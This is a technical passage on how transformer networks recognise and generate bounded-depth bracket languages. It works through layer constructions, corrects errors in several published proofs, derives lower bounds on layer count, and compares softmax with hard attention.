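The sum is 0 for equal codes and at least 1 for different ones, so the result is exactly 1 or 0, and checking it requires no tolerance. For `[` and `]`, the result is max(1 − 0, 0) = 1. For `(` and `]`, whose codes differ in both places, it is max(1 − 2, 0) = 0.

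With 128 types, L is 8, and the sum takes 16 hidden units (the numbers a feed-forward network computes between its two linear maps), followed by one more unit in a second step. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a general recipe that computes any logical function in a single step but uses one hidden unit for every combination of input bits. Two 8-bit codes have 65,536 combinations. Dropping every unit whose combination gives the answer 0 leaves 256 units, one for each possible code. Comparing bit by bit takes only 17 units, so it is the better choice when there are many types and the network has room for the second step.

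### The depth before a close bracket

In recognition, the attention head at a close bracket in position i has to find the top of the stack just before that bracket, so its query must contain the code for d(i − 1). This depth equals d(i) + 1 because a close bracket lowers the depth by one.

Without the shift, the network would reject correct strings. In `()[()]`, the `)` at position 5 has depth 1. A lookup at depth 1 returns the `[` at position 3, and the comparison reports a type error where there is none. In general, each close bracket would be compared with the open bracket that encloses its pair, or with the start token if nothing encloses it, so even `()` would be rejected.

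To make the shift, the first layer of the recogniser prepares codes for both d(i) − 1 and d(i) + 1, in the same way as the code for d(i). The openness bit o then selects one of them. For the sine coordinate the selection is

$$\max\bigl(\sin\theta(d_i-1)-(1-o_i),\,0\bigr)+\max\bigl(\sin\theta(d_i+1)-o_i,\,0\bigr),$$

and the cosine works the same way. All the coordinates lie between 0 and 1, so subtracting 1 from the unwanted one and cutting off negative numbers leaves 0. (The printed line for the cosine repeats the sine of d + 1 by mistake.) The selection is more than the task requires. Open brackets have no partner to check at this point, so the network could query d(i) + 1 everywhere and ignore the result at open brackets.

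A recogniser could also keep the generation network and check each symbol against the set of legal symbols computed one position earlier. It would accept and reject the right strings because those sets are correct. However, the network would need a third attention step to copy the set from position i − 1 to position i, and a fourth to collect the errors. Calculating the earlier depth arithmetically at position i saves one of these steps.

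### Three layers for recognition

With a single type of bracket, two layers are enough even for recognition. The first layer of the construction in *The Transformer Cookbook* computes d(i)/i and turns it into an error signal, max(−d(i)/i, 0), which is positive wherever the close brackets so far outnumber the open ones. The second layer averages this signal over the whole string. The last position accepts if the average is 0 and the depth there is 0. For `())`, the signal is 0, 0 and 1/3, and the average is 1/9, so the last position rejects the string. Several types require a third layer, which does a lookup between counting the depth and collecting the errors.

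Yao and colleagues state the three-layer result without proof in the 2021 conference version and prove it in the March 2023 revision. Both versions of the statement use the word "generate" for what the network does, although the heading above is about recognition, so a reader who skims the theorems can easily conclude that generation takes three layers instead of two.

#### Layer one: counting and clipping

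The first head computes d(i)/i as before. In recognition, though, the input may be any string, so the depth can fall below 0 or rise above D. The feed-forward network clips it in three steps:

$$u=\max\!\left(\frac{d_i+1}{i},0\right),\qquad v=\max\!\left(\frac{D+2}{i}-u,0\right),\qquad \frac{\tilde d_i}{i}=\max\!\left(\frac{D+2}{i}-v,0\right).$$

The clipped value is 0 for every negative depth, d + 1 for depths from 0 to D, and D + 2 for everything deeper. The depth code of this value replaces the code of the depth itself. For D = 2:

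| Depth | −1 or less | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Angle of the code | 0° | 18.4° | 45° | 71.6° | 90° |

The network sets the error bit if the sine of the angle is 0 or 1, because only the two forbidden ranges lie at the ends of the quarter circle. For D = 2, the legal sine closest to 1 is 0.949, so the gate needs a tolerance of about 0.05. Testing whether the cosine is 0 would detect the same strings with a gap of 0.316.

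For recognition, the start token has to count as 0. Counting it as an open bracket raises all depths by one, which caused no problem in generation. Here, though, a legal string that reaches depth D would have a counted depth of D + 1, and the clipping step would mark it as an error. The end token should also count as 0, so that it has the same depth as the last bracket.

#### Layer two: lookup and comparison

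The matching head searches with the shifted query, and the feed-forward network compares the two types. This comparison produces the error bit max(1 − o − same, 0). For a close bracket, o is 0, so the bit is the opposite of "same". For an open bracket, o is 1, so the bit is always 0. An OR gate combines this bit with the error bit from layer one.

The printed query gives the openness bit a weight of 1, but the score printed below it uses a weight of 2. The weight of 2 agrees with the stated bounds and the generation network, so the repaired query is (20D² **c**(d(i − 1)), 1, 2). The head picks the same bracket with either weight. For the `]` at position 6 of the running example, with D = 2, n = 6 and a weight of 1, the scores are 81.50 for the `[` at position 3, 81.17 for the closed `(` at position 1, and 80.83 for the `)` at position 5. The description of the partner's position also joins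 equal depth and openness with "or", but both conditions must hold.

#### Layer three: collecting the errors

The last head uses the error information as its score, so hard attention at the end token returns a position with an error if there is one. The network accepts if the returned position has no error. Averaging the error bits, as in the construction for one bracket type, would also give a positive number whenever there is an error, but a single error among n positions gives an average of only 1/n. A feed-forward network with fixed weights can't turn that into a clear 1 for every length, so a test outside the network would have to check whether the average is exactly 0.

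For this layer, the proof refers back to the layer-per-level construction, where each bracket has a match bit and the network accepts the string only if every bracket is matched. Open brackets in that network can attend to positions on their right. The three-layer recogniser uses future masking throughout, so an open bracket can't attend to the bracket that closes it, and its match bit would stay at 0 if it depended on doing so. Setting every open bracket's match bit to 1 from the start is enough to fix this, provided the network also checks that the depth at the end token is 0. The start and end tokens also need a match bit of 1, and the network skips the type comparison at the end token.

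#### What the count of layers includes

Three is the number of rounds of attention. The feed-forward networks between them carry out several operations in a row, such as clipping, normalisation and then the equality tests. A standard transformer's feed-forward network has only one step that sets negative numbers to zero, so a standard transformer would need some extra layers whose attention does nothing. The number of extra layers does not depend on D or the length of the string.

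*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can recognise two types of bracket with bounded depth only if its width, the number of coordinates per position, grows in proportion to the string's length N. The proof divides the string's symbols between two parties and shows that they must exchange at least N − 1 bits to decide whether the string belongs to Dyck-(2,2), which is more information than a narrow single layer can carry. This bound and the three-layer network leave open whether two layers would suffice.

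Some experiments use the word "recognition" more loosely. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) has its models predict the set of brackets that may come next, which is generation in the sense used here. After `[()]([`, for example, the right answer is `(`, `[` and `]`. The models have no output for the end symbol, so the only sign of an empty stack is that the answer contains no close bracket. The difference between recognition and generation also matters in training. Butoi and colleagues added objectives that earlier work had used as substitutes for recognition, and found that these did not reliably improve their recognisers.

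### Why every wrong string fails

Although depth ignores types, a type error cannot go undetected by causing errors in the later lookups. The following argument shows why.

Suppose we check a string outside Dyck-(k,D) with a stack, counting a depth above D as an error, and find the first error at position i. The prefix up to i − 1 has no errors, so its depths equal the stack heights. The error at position i can be one of three kinds.

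- If an open bracket takes the depth to D + 1, the clipping step sets the error bit.
- If a close bracket arrives when the stack is empty, the depth falls to −1, and the clipping step again sets the error bit.
- If a close bracket has the wrong type, the stack before it holds d(i − 1) brackets, at least one. By the selection rule, the latest open bracket with depth d(i − 1) is the stack top. The head returns it, the types differ, and the comparison sets the error bit.

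The third case uses no depths from beyond a type error, because the first type error is at position i. Future masking prevents later symbols from changing the error bit at i. Later lookups may return irrelevant brackets and set error bits wrongly, but no position can clear another position's error bit, and one error bit is enough to reject the input.

If the stack checker finds no error while reading, the only fault that can remain is an open bracket left over at the end. In that case the final depth is above 0, which the network detects at the end token. In a correct string, every close bracket is matched to its true partner, every depth is within bounds and the final depth is 0, so the network accepts.

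With D = 2, the recogniser gives these verdicts:

| String | Depths | What the close brackets find | Depth tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()[()]` | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | `(`, `(` and `[`, all of the right type | pass | accept |
| `()[())` | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | the last `)` finds `[` | pass | reject |
| `([)]` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | `)` finds `[`, and `]` finds `(` | pass | reject |
| `())` | 1, 0, −1 | the last `)` finds the start token | fail at position 3 | reject |
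| `((()))` | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | `(` each time | fail at position 3 | reject |
| `[()` | 1, 2, 1 | `)` finds `(` | fail at the end | reject |

The string `([)]` contains one bracket of each kind and its depths are all valid, so only the lookup can detect the error. The last bracket in `())` fails both the depth test and the type comparison, the latter because the start token's code, 00, differs from every bracket's code. The type comparison would therefore catch the first surplus close bracket even without the lower clip. It can't replace the upper clip, because every bracket in `((()))` has a partner of the right type and the string is wrong only because it exceeds the depth limit.

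## Cancelling matched pairs, one level of nesting per layer

A checker can also work without using depth. It removes every open bracket that is immediately followed by a close bracket of the same type, together with that close bracket, then repeats this on whatever remains. The string is correct if and only if this eventually removes every bracket. In the running example, `()[()]`, the first pass removes both round pairs and leaves `[]`, which the second pass removes.

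Yao and colleagues use a separate layer for each pass. For every k and D, their layer-per-level construction recognises Dyck-(k,D) with D + 1 layers. The first D layers cancel matched pairs, and the last checks for unmatched brackets. The construction uses only hard attention, without averaging or layer normalisation. As printed, it rejects many correct strings, including the running example, and needs two small repairs.

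### Heads that skip cancelled brackets

A transformer can't shorten its input, so the network marks the cancelled brackets and skips them. The vector at each position holds the type code, the openness bit, the position i/n, and two bits that start at 0, the match bit m and the error bit e. The network sets m to 1 when it cancels the bracket and e to 1 when it finds a mistake there. The string sits between a start token, which counts as open, and an end token, which counts as closed.

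Each cancelling layer has three heads. One copies the position's own vector. The left head has a strict future mask and the right head a strict past mask, and their scores are

$$\text{left: } \frac{j}{n} - m_j \quad (j<i), \qquad\qquad \text{right: } 1-\frac{j}{n} - m_j \quad (j>i).$$

A match bit of 1 lowers a position's score by 1, which is more than any difference in j/n can offset. The left head therefore returns the latest unmatched position before i, and the right head returns the earliest unmatched position after i.

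The query is the constant 1 at every position, whereas the query of the matching head carries a depth. Here only the keys change, because the match bits change from layer to layer. For the `]` at position 6 of the running example, with the start token at position 0, the end token at position 7 and n = 7, the left head computes these scores:

| Position j | 0 (start) | 1 `(` | 2 `)` | 3 `[` | 4 `(` | 5 `)` |
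|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | **0.71** |
| Round 2 | 0 | −0.86 | −0.71 | **0.43** | −0.43 | −0.29 |

In round 1 the head returns the neighbouring `)`. By round 2 the network has cancelled both pairs of parentheses, so the head returns the correct match, the `[` at position 3.

The feed-forward network then updates the two bits. It compares an open bracket with the symbol from the right head and a close bracket with the symbol from the left head. If both symbols are open or both are closed, nothing changes. If one is open and the other closed, the network sets the match bit when the types agree and the error bit when they differ. Writing s for the result of the type comparison, the printed rule is

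$$\begin{aligned}
m_i' &= m_i \lor (o_i \land \lnot o_{\text{right}} \land s_{\text{right}}) \lor (\lnot o_i \land o_{\text{left}} \land s_{\text{left}})\\
e_i' &= e_i \lor (o_i \land \lnot o_{\text{right}} \land \lnot s_{\text{right}}) \lor (\lnot o_i \land o_{\text{left}} \land \lnot s_{\text{left}}).
\end{aligned}$$

The network processes the two ends of a pair separately, but both match bits change in the same layer. This is because if i and j are both unmatched and j is the nearest unmatched position to the right of i, then i is the nearest unmatched position to the left of j.

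The checker needs the right head even though it only has to test close brackets. The `]` at position 6 can skip the `(` at position 4 in round 2 only if the match bit of that `(` is already 1, and the right head sets that bit.

The last layer has a single head with the constant query 1, the key e + 1 − m and the value (e, m). A matched position without an error has key 0, and every other position has a key of at least 1. Hard attention at the end token therefore returns the value of a faulty position if there is one, and the network accepts only if the returned pair is (0, 1). Ties don't matter, because all positions that share a top score above 0 are faulty.

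### False errors in the printed rule

The printed rule doesn't test whether position i is already matched. This is harmless for the match bit, which stays at 1 once it is set. The error bit, however, can change long after the network has cancelled a bracket correctly. Round 2 of the running example shows this:

| Position | Symbol | Already matched | Compared with | Printed rule | With the repair |
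|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | yes | `[` at position 3 | no change | no change |
| 2 | `)` | yes | start token | **error** | no change |
| 3 | `[` | no | `]` at position 6 | match | match |
| 4 | `(` | yes | `]` at position 6 | **error** | no change |
| 5 | `)` | yes | `[` at position 3 | **error** | no change |
| 6 | `]` | no | `[` at position 3 | match | match |

The `(` at position 4 is already matched in round 1. In round 2 the nearest unmatched symbol to its right is the `]`, which has a different type, so the rule reports an error and the final layer rejects a correct string. Even `()` fails whenever D is at least 2, because in round 2 the network compares the two brackets with the start and end tokens. The string `(())` raises no false error with D = 2, since the inner and outer pairs have the same type, so a test on strings of that kind would miss the fault.

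Requiring that position i is still unmatched fixes the rule:

$$e_i' = e_i \lor \bigl(\lnot m_i \land \bigl[(o_i \land \lnot o_{\text{right}} \land \lnot s_{\text{right}}) \lor (\lnot o_i \land o_{\text{left}} \land \lnot s_{\text{left}})\bigr]\bigr).$$

With this condition, every error at a bracket is genuine. If the nearest unmatched symbol to the right of an unmatched `(` is a `]`, the network has already cancelled everything between them, so neither bracket can be matched later. The same applies to an unmatched close bracket directly after the start token, or an unmatched open bracket directly before the end token.

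The error bit is therefore redundant. Every mistake leaves at least one bracket unmatched, and the last layer detects this from the match bits alone. Dropping the error bit would be an even simpler repair.

The second fault concerns the start and end tokens. After two rounds with D = 2, all six brackets of the running example are matched, but the start and end tokens still have m = 0. Their final key is 1, so the last head returns one of them and the network rejects the string. It also rejects every other correct string whose depth is exactly D. In shallower strings, the two tokens eventually become each other's nearest unmatched symbol. They then match if they share a type code and otherwise raise a false error.

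The final test has to exempt the start and end tokens. A bit b that is 1 for these tokens and 0 for brackets is enough, with the last layer using the key e + 1 − m − b and the value (e, m + b). The update leaves both tokens unchanged, so they remain unmatched and mark the ends of the string while the network cancels pairs.

### Why D rounds are enough

The repaired network accepts exactly the strings of Dyck-(k,D). The proof has two parts.

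The rounds reduce only correct strings to nothing. Inserting a matching pair such as `()` anywhere in a correct string gives another correct string. If the rounds reduce a string to nothing, we can rebuild it from the empty string, which is correct, by putting the pairs back in reverse order. Each insertion keeps the string correct, so the original is correct too.

Each round lowers the maximum depth d of a nonempty correct string by exactly one. An open bracket at depth d can't have another open bracket directly after it, so the next symbol is its partner, and the round removes both. Removing an adjacent pair doesn't change the depth at any other position, so the new maximum depth is at most d − 1. If d is at least 2, some open bracket at depth d − 1 has another open bracket directly after it. The outer bracket isn't next to its partner, so it survives, and the new maximum depth is exactly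 d − 1.

A correct string of depth d therefore takes exactly d rounds to disappear. With D rounds, the network empties every correct string of depth up to D and leaves at least one pair in any deeper one. For example, two rounds reduce `((()))` to `()`, so a network built for D = 2 rejects the original string.

The number of levels of nesting inside a pair determines the round in which the network cancels it, regardless of the pair's own depth. In the running example, the pair at positions 1 and 2 is at the outermost level and the pair at positions 4 and 5 is one level deeper, but the network cancels both in round 1 because neither contains another pair. In each round, the network simultaneously cancels all pairs with no uncancelled brackets inside them.

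### Generation with the same layers

Yao and colleagues also adapt the network to generation, using D layers. They append a generation token to the prefix and use its left head to find the stack top. In a valid prefix, the brackets after the stack top form a correctly matched string of depth at most D − 1. These brackets are all cancelled after D − 1 rounds, so the head returns the stack top in round D. If the stack is empty, the head returns a close bracket or the start token.

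The network also has to detect whether the depth has reached D, but the counter as printed doesn't work. It adds 1 only when the generation token finds an open bracket of its own type. No bracket has that type, so the count stays at 0, and the network would allow an open bracket at the maximum depth.

One extra layer makes a working count possible. In every round, each unmatched open bracket receives a new number. The number is 1 if the bracket's right head returns the generation token. If the head returns an open bracket with a positive number, the new number is one more than that bracket's number. Otherwise it is 0. After D rounds, some bracket has the number D exactly when D brackets are on the stack, and the generation token can search for that bracket in layer D + 1.

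For a language model, the past mask is a greater drawback than the extra layer. The bits at earlier brackets depend on later symbols, so the network must reprocess the whole prefix for each new symbol. A model that uses only future masking computes the vectors at each position once and can reuse them.

### The algorithm as a program

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, write the same algorithm as a short program. Their language, B-RASP, is a version of RASP in which every variable is a row of true or false values, one for each position. An attention operation picks the latest or the earliest position that meets a condition and returns a true or false value from there. If no position qualifies, it returns a default. One line of the bracket program is

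$$B(i) := \blacktriangleright_j\,[\,j<i,\ \lnot I(j)\,]\ \ \text{open}(j) : 0 .$$

The triangle selects the latest position that satisfies the mask and the condition, which are in the square brackets. The value and the default come after the brackets. B is therefore true at position i if the latest earlier position outside I holds an open bracket.

The program handles one bracket type and depth 2. On `()(())`, which is the running example with all brackets made round, it computes these rows:

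| Row | True at a position if | `(` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | the previous symbol is `(` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S | the next symbol is `)` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I | it is `(` and S is true, or `)` and P is true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | the latest earlier position outside I holds `(` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | the earliest later position outside I holds `)` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
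| C | I is true, or it is `(` and A is true, or it is `)` and B is true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A final attention operation checks for a position where C is false and finds none here, so the program accepts. On `((()))`, row I contains only the innermost pair and C adds the middle pair. C is false at both ends of the string, so the program rejects.

P and S take one attention step, B and A take a second, and the final search takes a third, for a total of D + 1 = 3. Yang and colleagues prove that a program with a given number of successive attention steps can be converted into a multi-head transformer with the same number of layers. They say that extending the program to more bracket types and greater depths is straightforward.

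The program needs neither repair. It has no error bits, and the default value replaces the start and end tokens. It also needs no positional encoding, because its operations specify the latest or earliest position, as a tie rule does.

Without positional encodings, the numbers in such a network come from a finite set that doesn't depend on the length of the string, so a constant number of bits of precision is enough. Yao and colleagues had stated a theorem that a hard-attention network needs precision that grows at least like log n to recognise Dyck-(k,2). Yang and colleagues point out the contradiction and report that one of Yao's co-authors, Binghui Peng, told them that a lemma in the proof is false. The layer-per-level network needs log n bits because it stores i/n, not because the bracket language requires them.

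*The Transformer Cookbook* presents the same algorithm with numbers instead of true and false. Each position stores +1 or −1 for the bracket, an active bit, two scratch coordinates for the neighbours' brackets, and i/n. The active bit is the reverse of the match bit, so it starts at 1 and becomes 0 when the bracket finds its partner. With k bracket types, the first coordinate takes the values ±1 to ±k, and an open bracket and the following close bracket are partners when their numbers add up to 0. The network repeats the search D times and has no error bits.

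The printed score for the second round, j/n − (a − 1), has a sign error and should be j/n + (a − 1). The printed version adds 1 to the score of every matched bracket. In `(())`, the last bracket should attend to the first, but the printed scores for positions 1 to 3 are 0.25, 1.5 and 1.75, so hard attention selects the `)` at position 3 and the outer pair stays active. The corrected scores are 0.25, −0.5 and −0.25, so hard attention selects position 1. The head that searches to the right also needs −j/n in place of j/n, or it would return the farthest active bracket instead of the nearest.

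### What the 2026 verification proves

Wang, Wang and Kang (2026), in *An Algebra of Transformers*, offer a verification of the Cookbook's network for one bracket type and depth 2. They use process algebra, a method for reasoning about systems as sequences of actions. One action reads the string w, a series of internal actions stands for the embedding, attention and feed-forward steps, and another action outputs the final active bits a′. An operator τ then hides the internal actions. The theorem states that the network T satisfies

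$$\tau(T) = \text{read}(w) \circ \text{write}(a_1',\dots,a_n') \circ \tau(T),$$

where ∘ means "followed by". In words, the network reads a string, outputs its active bits and returns to waiting for input.

The proof replaces every internal action with a silent step and then removes the silent steps according to the axioms of the algebra. At no point does it use what those actions compute. A network with the same sequence of steps but different weights would satisfy the same equation, even if its active bits were wrong. In fact, Wang and colleagues reproduce the Cookbook's score with the wrong sign, and the theorem holds regardless. (Their separate definition of the nearest active brackets is correct.)

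Recognition relies on the claim that all the final active bits are 0 exactly when the string is correct and has depth at most 2. Wang and colleagues state this criterion without a proof and leave the test for zeros to the environment outside the network. They do derive the corresponding criterion from the prefix counts for their other bracket network, which handles a single type without a depth limit. For the depth-2 case, the argument that each round lowers the depth by exactly one supplies the missing proof.

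### Comparison with the two-layer construction

The following table sets the repaired layer-per-level network beside the two-layer construction and its three-layer version for recognition.

| | Layer-per-level | Two-layer | Three-layer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | recognition | generation | recognition |
| Attention layers | D + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Heads | 3 per cancelling layer, 1 in the last | 2 per layer, plus 1 if no encoding supplies 1/i | the same in layers one and two, then 1 to collect errors |
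| Masking | future and past | future only | future only |
| Numbers stored per token in each layer | type code + 4 | type code + 4 | type code + 6, plus shifted depth codes |
| Precision | order of log n bits | order of log n bits | order of log n bits |
| Attention type | hard | averaging, then hard | averaging, then hard twice |
| Layer normalisation | no | yes | yes |
| Role of D | number of layers | fixed number in the weights | fixed number in the weights |

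The four extra numbers in the layer-per-level network are the openness bit, the position, the match bit and the error bit. The two-layer construction replaces the last two with the depth code, so storage per layer is about the same. But as Yao and colleagues note, total storage over all layers grows like D log k in the layer-per-level network and like log k in the two-layer construction.

The two networks need similar numbers of layers when nesting is shallow. For recognition with D = 1, the layer-per-level network needs two layers and the other needs three. With D = 2, both need three. With D = 10, the layer-per-level network needs eleven, while the other still needs three. The layer-per-level network's feed-forward steps are simpler, since they only combine bits.

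### Whether the layers must grow with D

The two-layer construction saves layers partly by averaging, which a network with only hard attention can't do. If such a network also has no positional encodings, known results show that its number of layers has to grow with D.

Yang and colleagues prove that every extra layer lets these networks recognise more languages. They do this by matching layers with formulas of linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about order. Its operator "since" is defined so that "φ since ψ" is true at a position if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position in between. With future masking and the rightmost tie rule, r layers recognise exactly the languages that formulas with "since" nested r deep can define.

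The proof separating r layers from r + 1 uses the language of strings over a, b and c that contain r + 1 consecutive a's after every c is deleted. This language has no nesting, so the result doesn't rule out that a fixed number of layers is enough for brackets of every depth.

A measure from the theory of star-free languages, dot-depth, does settle the question. Level 0 contains the languages that are finite or have a finite complement. Each further level adds what one can build from the previous level by concatenating languages and then taking unions, intersections and complements. The dot-depth of a language is the first level that contains it. Knast and Brzozowski (1978), in *The dot-depth hierarchy of star-free languages is infinite*, proved that the levels never stop growing. Pin (2016), in *The dot-depth hierarchy, 45 years later*, gives a sequence of languages that shows this:

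$$D_0=\{\text{empty string}\}, \qquad D_{n+1} = (a\,D_n\,b)^*,$$

where the star means any number of repetitions. The language with index n has dot-depth exactly n. If a stands for `(` and b for `)`, it is Dyck-(1,n), so Dyck-(1,D) has dot-depth exactly D.

Dot-depth also reflects how quantifiers alternate in first-order formulas, which describe positions using "there is" and "for every". Pin explains that, from level 1 on, level n contains exactly the languages definable by combinations of formulas with n alternating blocks of quantifiers.

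A hard-attention layer adds at most one block. Yang and colleagues show that one can rewrite a network with r layers as a B-RASP program with r successive attention steps, so only true or false values matter. Suppose a head picks the latest position j before i that meets a condition S, and returns the value V from there. The result is true exactly when

$$\exists j<i\ \bigl[\,S(j)\land V(j)\land \forall h\,(j<h<i \rightarrow \lnot S(h))\,\bigr],$$

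or when no position meets S and the default is true. The result is false under a condition of the same form, with V(j) and the default negated. Negating that condition gives a second description of "true", one that begins with "for every". Suppose S and V each have two descriptions with m blocks, one beginning with each quantifier. The new value then has two descriptions with m + 1 blocks. The same argument applies to the earliest position and to searches to the right.

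The symbols need no quantifiers, so the first layer produces values that need at most two blocks, and r layers produce values that need at most r + 1. A network that recognises Dyck-(1,D) must have r + 1 ≥ D, so **it needs at least D − 1 layers**. The bound also holds for more bracket types, because a network for Dyck-(k,D) recognises Dyck-(1,D) when the input contains only one type.

The bracket program needs D + 1 layers, so the minimum for this kind of network lies between D − 1 and D + 1. For D = 10, that means nine, ten or eleven layers.

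The bound doesn't cover networks that use averaging, so it is consistent with the two-layer construction. It also doesn't cover every hard-attention network that uses i/n as an encoding. The layer-per-level network uses i/n only to find the nearest unmatched bracket, and a tie rule could do the same job. But another network might use i/n to get by with fewer layers.

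## When softmax replaces the hard choice

Yao and colleagues call the two-layer construction a soft-attention network, but they describe its matching head as a hard-attention head. The term "soft attention" fits the first layer, whose counting head needs only an even average, which softmax computes exactly. The matching head has to single out one position, and softmax can't do that.

### The worked scores as weights

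At position 5 of the running example `()[()]`, the matching head gives positions 1 to 5 the scores 82.17, 76.23, 82.50, 74.22 and 80.83. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. The correct bracket, the `[` at position 3, scores 2/n = 1/3 higher than the already matched `(` at position 1, so it gets e^(1/3) ≈ 1.4 times as much weight. The five weights are 38%, 0.1%, 52%, 0.01% and 10%.

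The feed-forward network then receives a mixture of bracket types. With the codes 10 for square brackets and 01 for round ones, the retrieved code is about (0.52, 0.48) instead of (1, 0). The legal symbol `]` scores 1.05, the illegal end symbol 1.00 and the illegal `)` 0.95. With hard attention, they score 2, 1 and 0. With the output scaling chosen earlier for k = 2, the probability of `]` falls from 31% to 8%, below the 20% threshold.

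The network still ranks the three symbols correctly here, but only because the string is short. Suppose 498 copies of `()` replace the single pair in front of `[()]`, so that n = 1,000. After position 999, the stack top is the `[` at position 997. The 498 open round brackets before it have already been closed, but they also have depth 1. All the recency terms lie between 0 and 1, so no open bracket at this depth can have more than e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another. The `[` gets 0.3% of the attention, compared with the 0.2% it would get from an even average over the 499 open brackets at depth 1. The head now returns something very close to the code for a round bracket, and the network prefers `)` to `]`.

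As n grows, the attention weights of neighbouring candidates differ by a factor of only e^(2/n), which tends to 1. The depth term still suppresses brackets at other depths, and a close bracket at the right depth gets about a seventh of the weight of an open bracket in the same place. The head therefore computes an average, with slightly more weight on nearer positions, over all the brackets at one depth, most of which may have closed long ago.

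### Lowering the temperature

Multiplying all the scores by a number η before the softmax widens every gap. This number is called the inverse temperature. Yao and colleagues note in their appendix that softmax can imitate hard attention if η is of order n log(nD) and the network rounds each attention weight to the nearest multiple of 1/(Cn), for a large constant C. They say this about the layer-per-level construction, where neighbouring positions differ in score by 1/n, but the same arithmetic works for the matching head. A competitor's weight rounds to zero if it is below 1/(2Cn). With a margin of 2/n, this requires roughly

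$$e^{-2\eta/n} < \frac{1}{2Cn}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta > \frac{n}{2}\,\ln(2Cn).$$

For the running example with C = 10, η must exceed 14.4. At η = 15, the closed bracket at position 1 gets 0.7% of the weight, which is less than half of 1/60, so it rounds to zero. For n = 1,000, η must be about 5,000.

Rounding the attention weights is an unusual operation, and a feed-forward network can't easily do it. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* proves that rounding numbers to p bits with ℓ layers of width m requires (2m)^ℓ ≥ 2^p. Since p grows like log n, a network of fixed size fails on long strings. Rounding the retrieved type bits, as *The Transformer Cookbook* does, is much easier because each bit has only two correct values. If every other position's score is at least ln(8n) below the highest after scaling, those positions together hold less than an eighth of the weight, and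 a small feed-forward network can restore each bit to 0 or 1.

The logarithm is also avoidable. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* considers scores that fall by at least γ with every step away from the best position. The other positions' weights then shrink at least geometrically with distance, and the output differs from that of hard attention by at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value, regardless of the string's length.

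The matching head's scores already have this shape. An earlier open bracket at the right depth trails by exactly its distance divided by n. Any other competitor loses at least 2 on depth or openness and can regain at most its distance divided by n. No distance exceeds n, so it still trails by at least its distance divided by n. Multiplying all the scores by 3n therefore gives γ = 3 and an error of at most 4e^(−3) ≈ 0.2 in each type bit. The function

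$$f(x) = 2\max(x-\tfrac14,\,0) - 2\max(x-\tfrac34,\,0)$$

then restores the exact bits with two hidden units. In the thousand-symbol string, the right bracket's share rises from 0.3% to 99.8%.

Using softmax requires a multiplier that depends on the input length, n. Either the softmax must use a temperature that changes with n, or the network must receive n as an input and multiply its queries by it. A model that generates text from left to right doesn't know the final length, so in that case the paper replaces j/n with −1/j and scales the scores at position i by a multiple of i², which reaches millions by position 1,000.

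To keep a fixed gap between legal and illegal symbols, a softmax network seems to need something that magnifies differences by a factor of n, the string length. Under Hahn's bound, changing one symbol shifts a smooth network's output by only O(1/n). But changing the stack top from `[` to `(` changes the legal close bracket from `]` to `)`, however long the string is. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* lists four possible sources of the magnification: temperature, rounding, layer normalisation and positional encodings that grow with n. The paper conjectures that no smaller factor is enough for the two methods it studies.

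Low temperatures also amplify errors from earlier layers. The paper's error bound for one layer has two parts, one for the softmax approximation and one for the incoming error multiplied by the inverse temperature. For Dyck-k, where the margin is of order 1/n³, the paper's general theorem gives an inverse temperature of order n³ log n, which is several million for a string of 100 symbols.

### Why a steeper recency term is not enough

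An alternative is to leave the temperature unchanged and strengthen only the recency term. Suppose the score is a content term, which depends on depth and openness, plus a recency term r(j), which increases with position j. Let g be the correct bracket's content score minus that of a bracket with the wrong depth or openness.

The right bracket can stand anywhere in the string, with a closed bracket of the same depth two positions before it. To outweigh that neighbour by a fixed factor e^δ, r must rise by at least δ over every two positions. Over the whole string it then rises by about δn/2. Now consider `[()()…()`, where the right bracket comes first and mismatches continue to the end. The right bracket has the top score only if

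$$g > r(n) - r(1) \approx \frac{\delta n}{2}.$$

With a fixed g, a nearby mismatch therefore outscores the partner once the partner is far enough away. To get odds of e³, about 20 to 1, between neighbours in a string of 1,000 symbols, g has to be about 1,500. The matching head guarantees a g of only 2, so with a recency term that rises by 1.5 per position, it already picks the wrong bracket at position 5 of the running example.

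Changing the shape of r doesn't help. A function that levels off, such as −1/j or log j, keeps the total rise small, but it gives neighbouring positions late in the string nearly equal values. The original term j/n has this problem at every position. Multiplying the whole score by 3n satisfies the inequality because it makes g grow with n as well.

The same conflict affects ALiBi, a common method that subtracts a multiple of the distance from each attention score. Tan, Courville and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention* that ALiBi's weights fall off exponentially with distance whatever the content scores are.

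### Letting the nearest match win

The penalty on an old bracket should depend on how many matching brackets have come since, rather than on how many symbols. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, built this into an attention rule that they call geometric attention. Each score passes through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives a match probability between 0 and 1. A position's weight is its own match probability times the probability that no closer position matches. If the head looks only to the left, the rule is

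$$p_{ij} = \sigma(s_{ij}), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = p_{ij}\prod_{j<m<i}(1-p_{im}).$$

This one-directional form is called stick-breaking attention. The head starts with a stick of length 1 and moves left from position i, and each position breaks off the fraction p of what remains. *ModuleFormer* (2023) used it in a left-to-right language model so that heads would attend to the latest matching token. Tan and colleagues trained models of up to three billion parameters with it.

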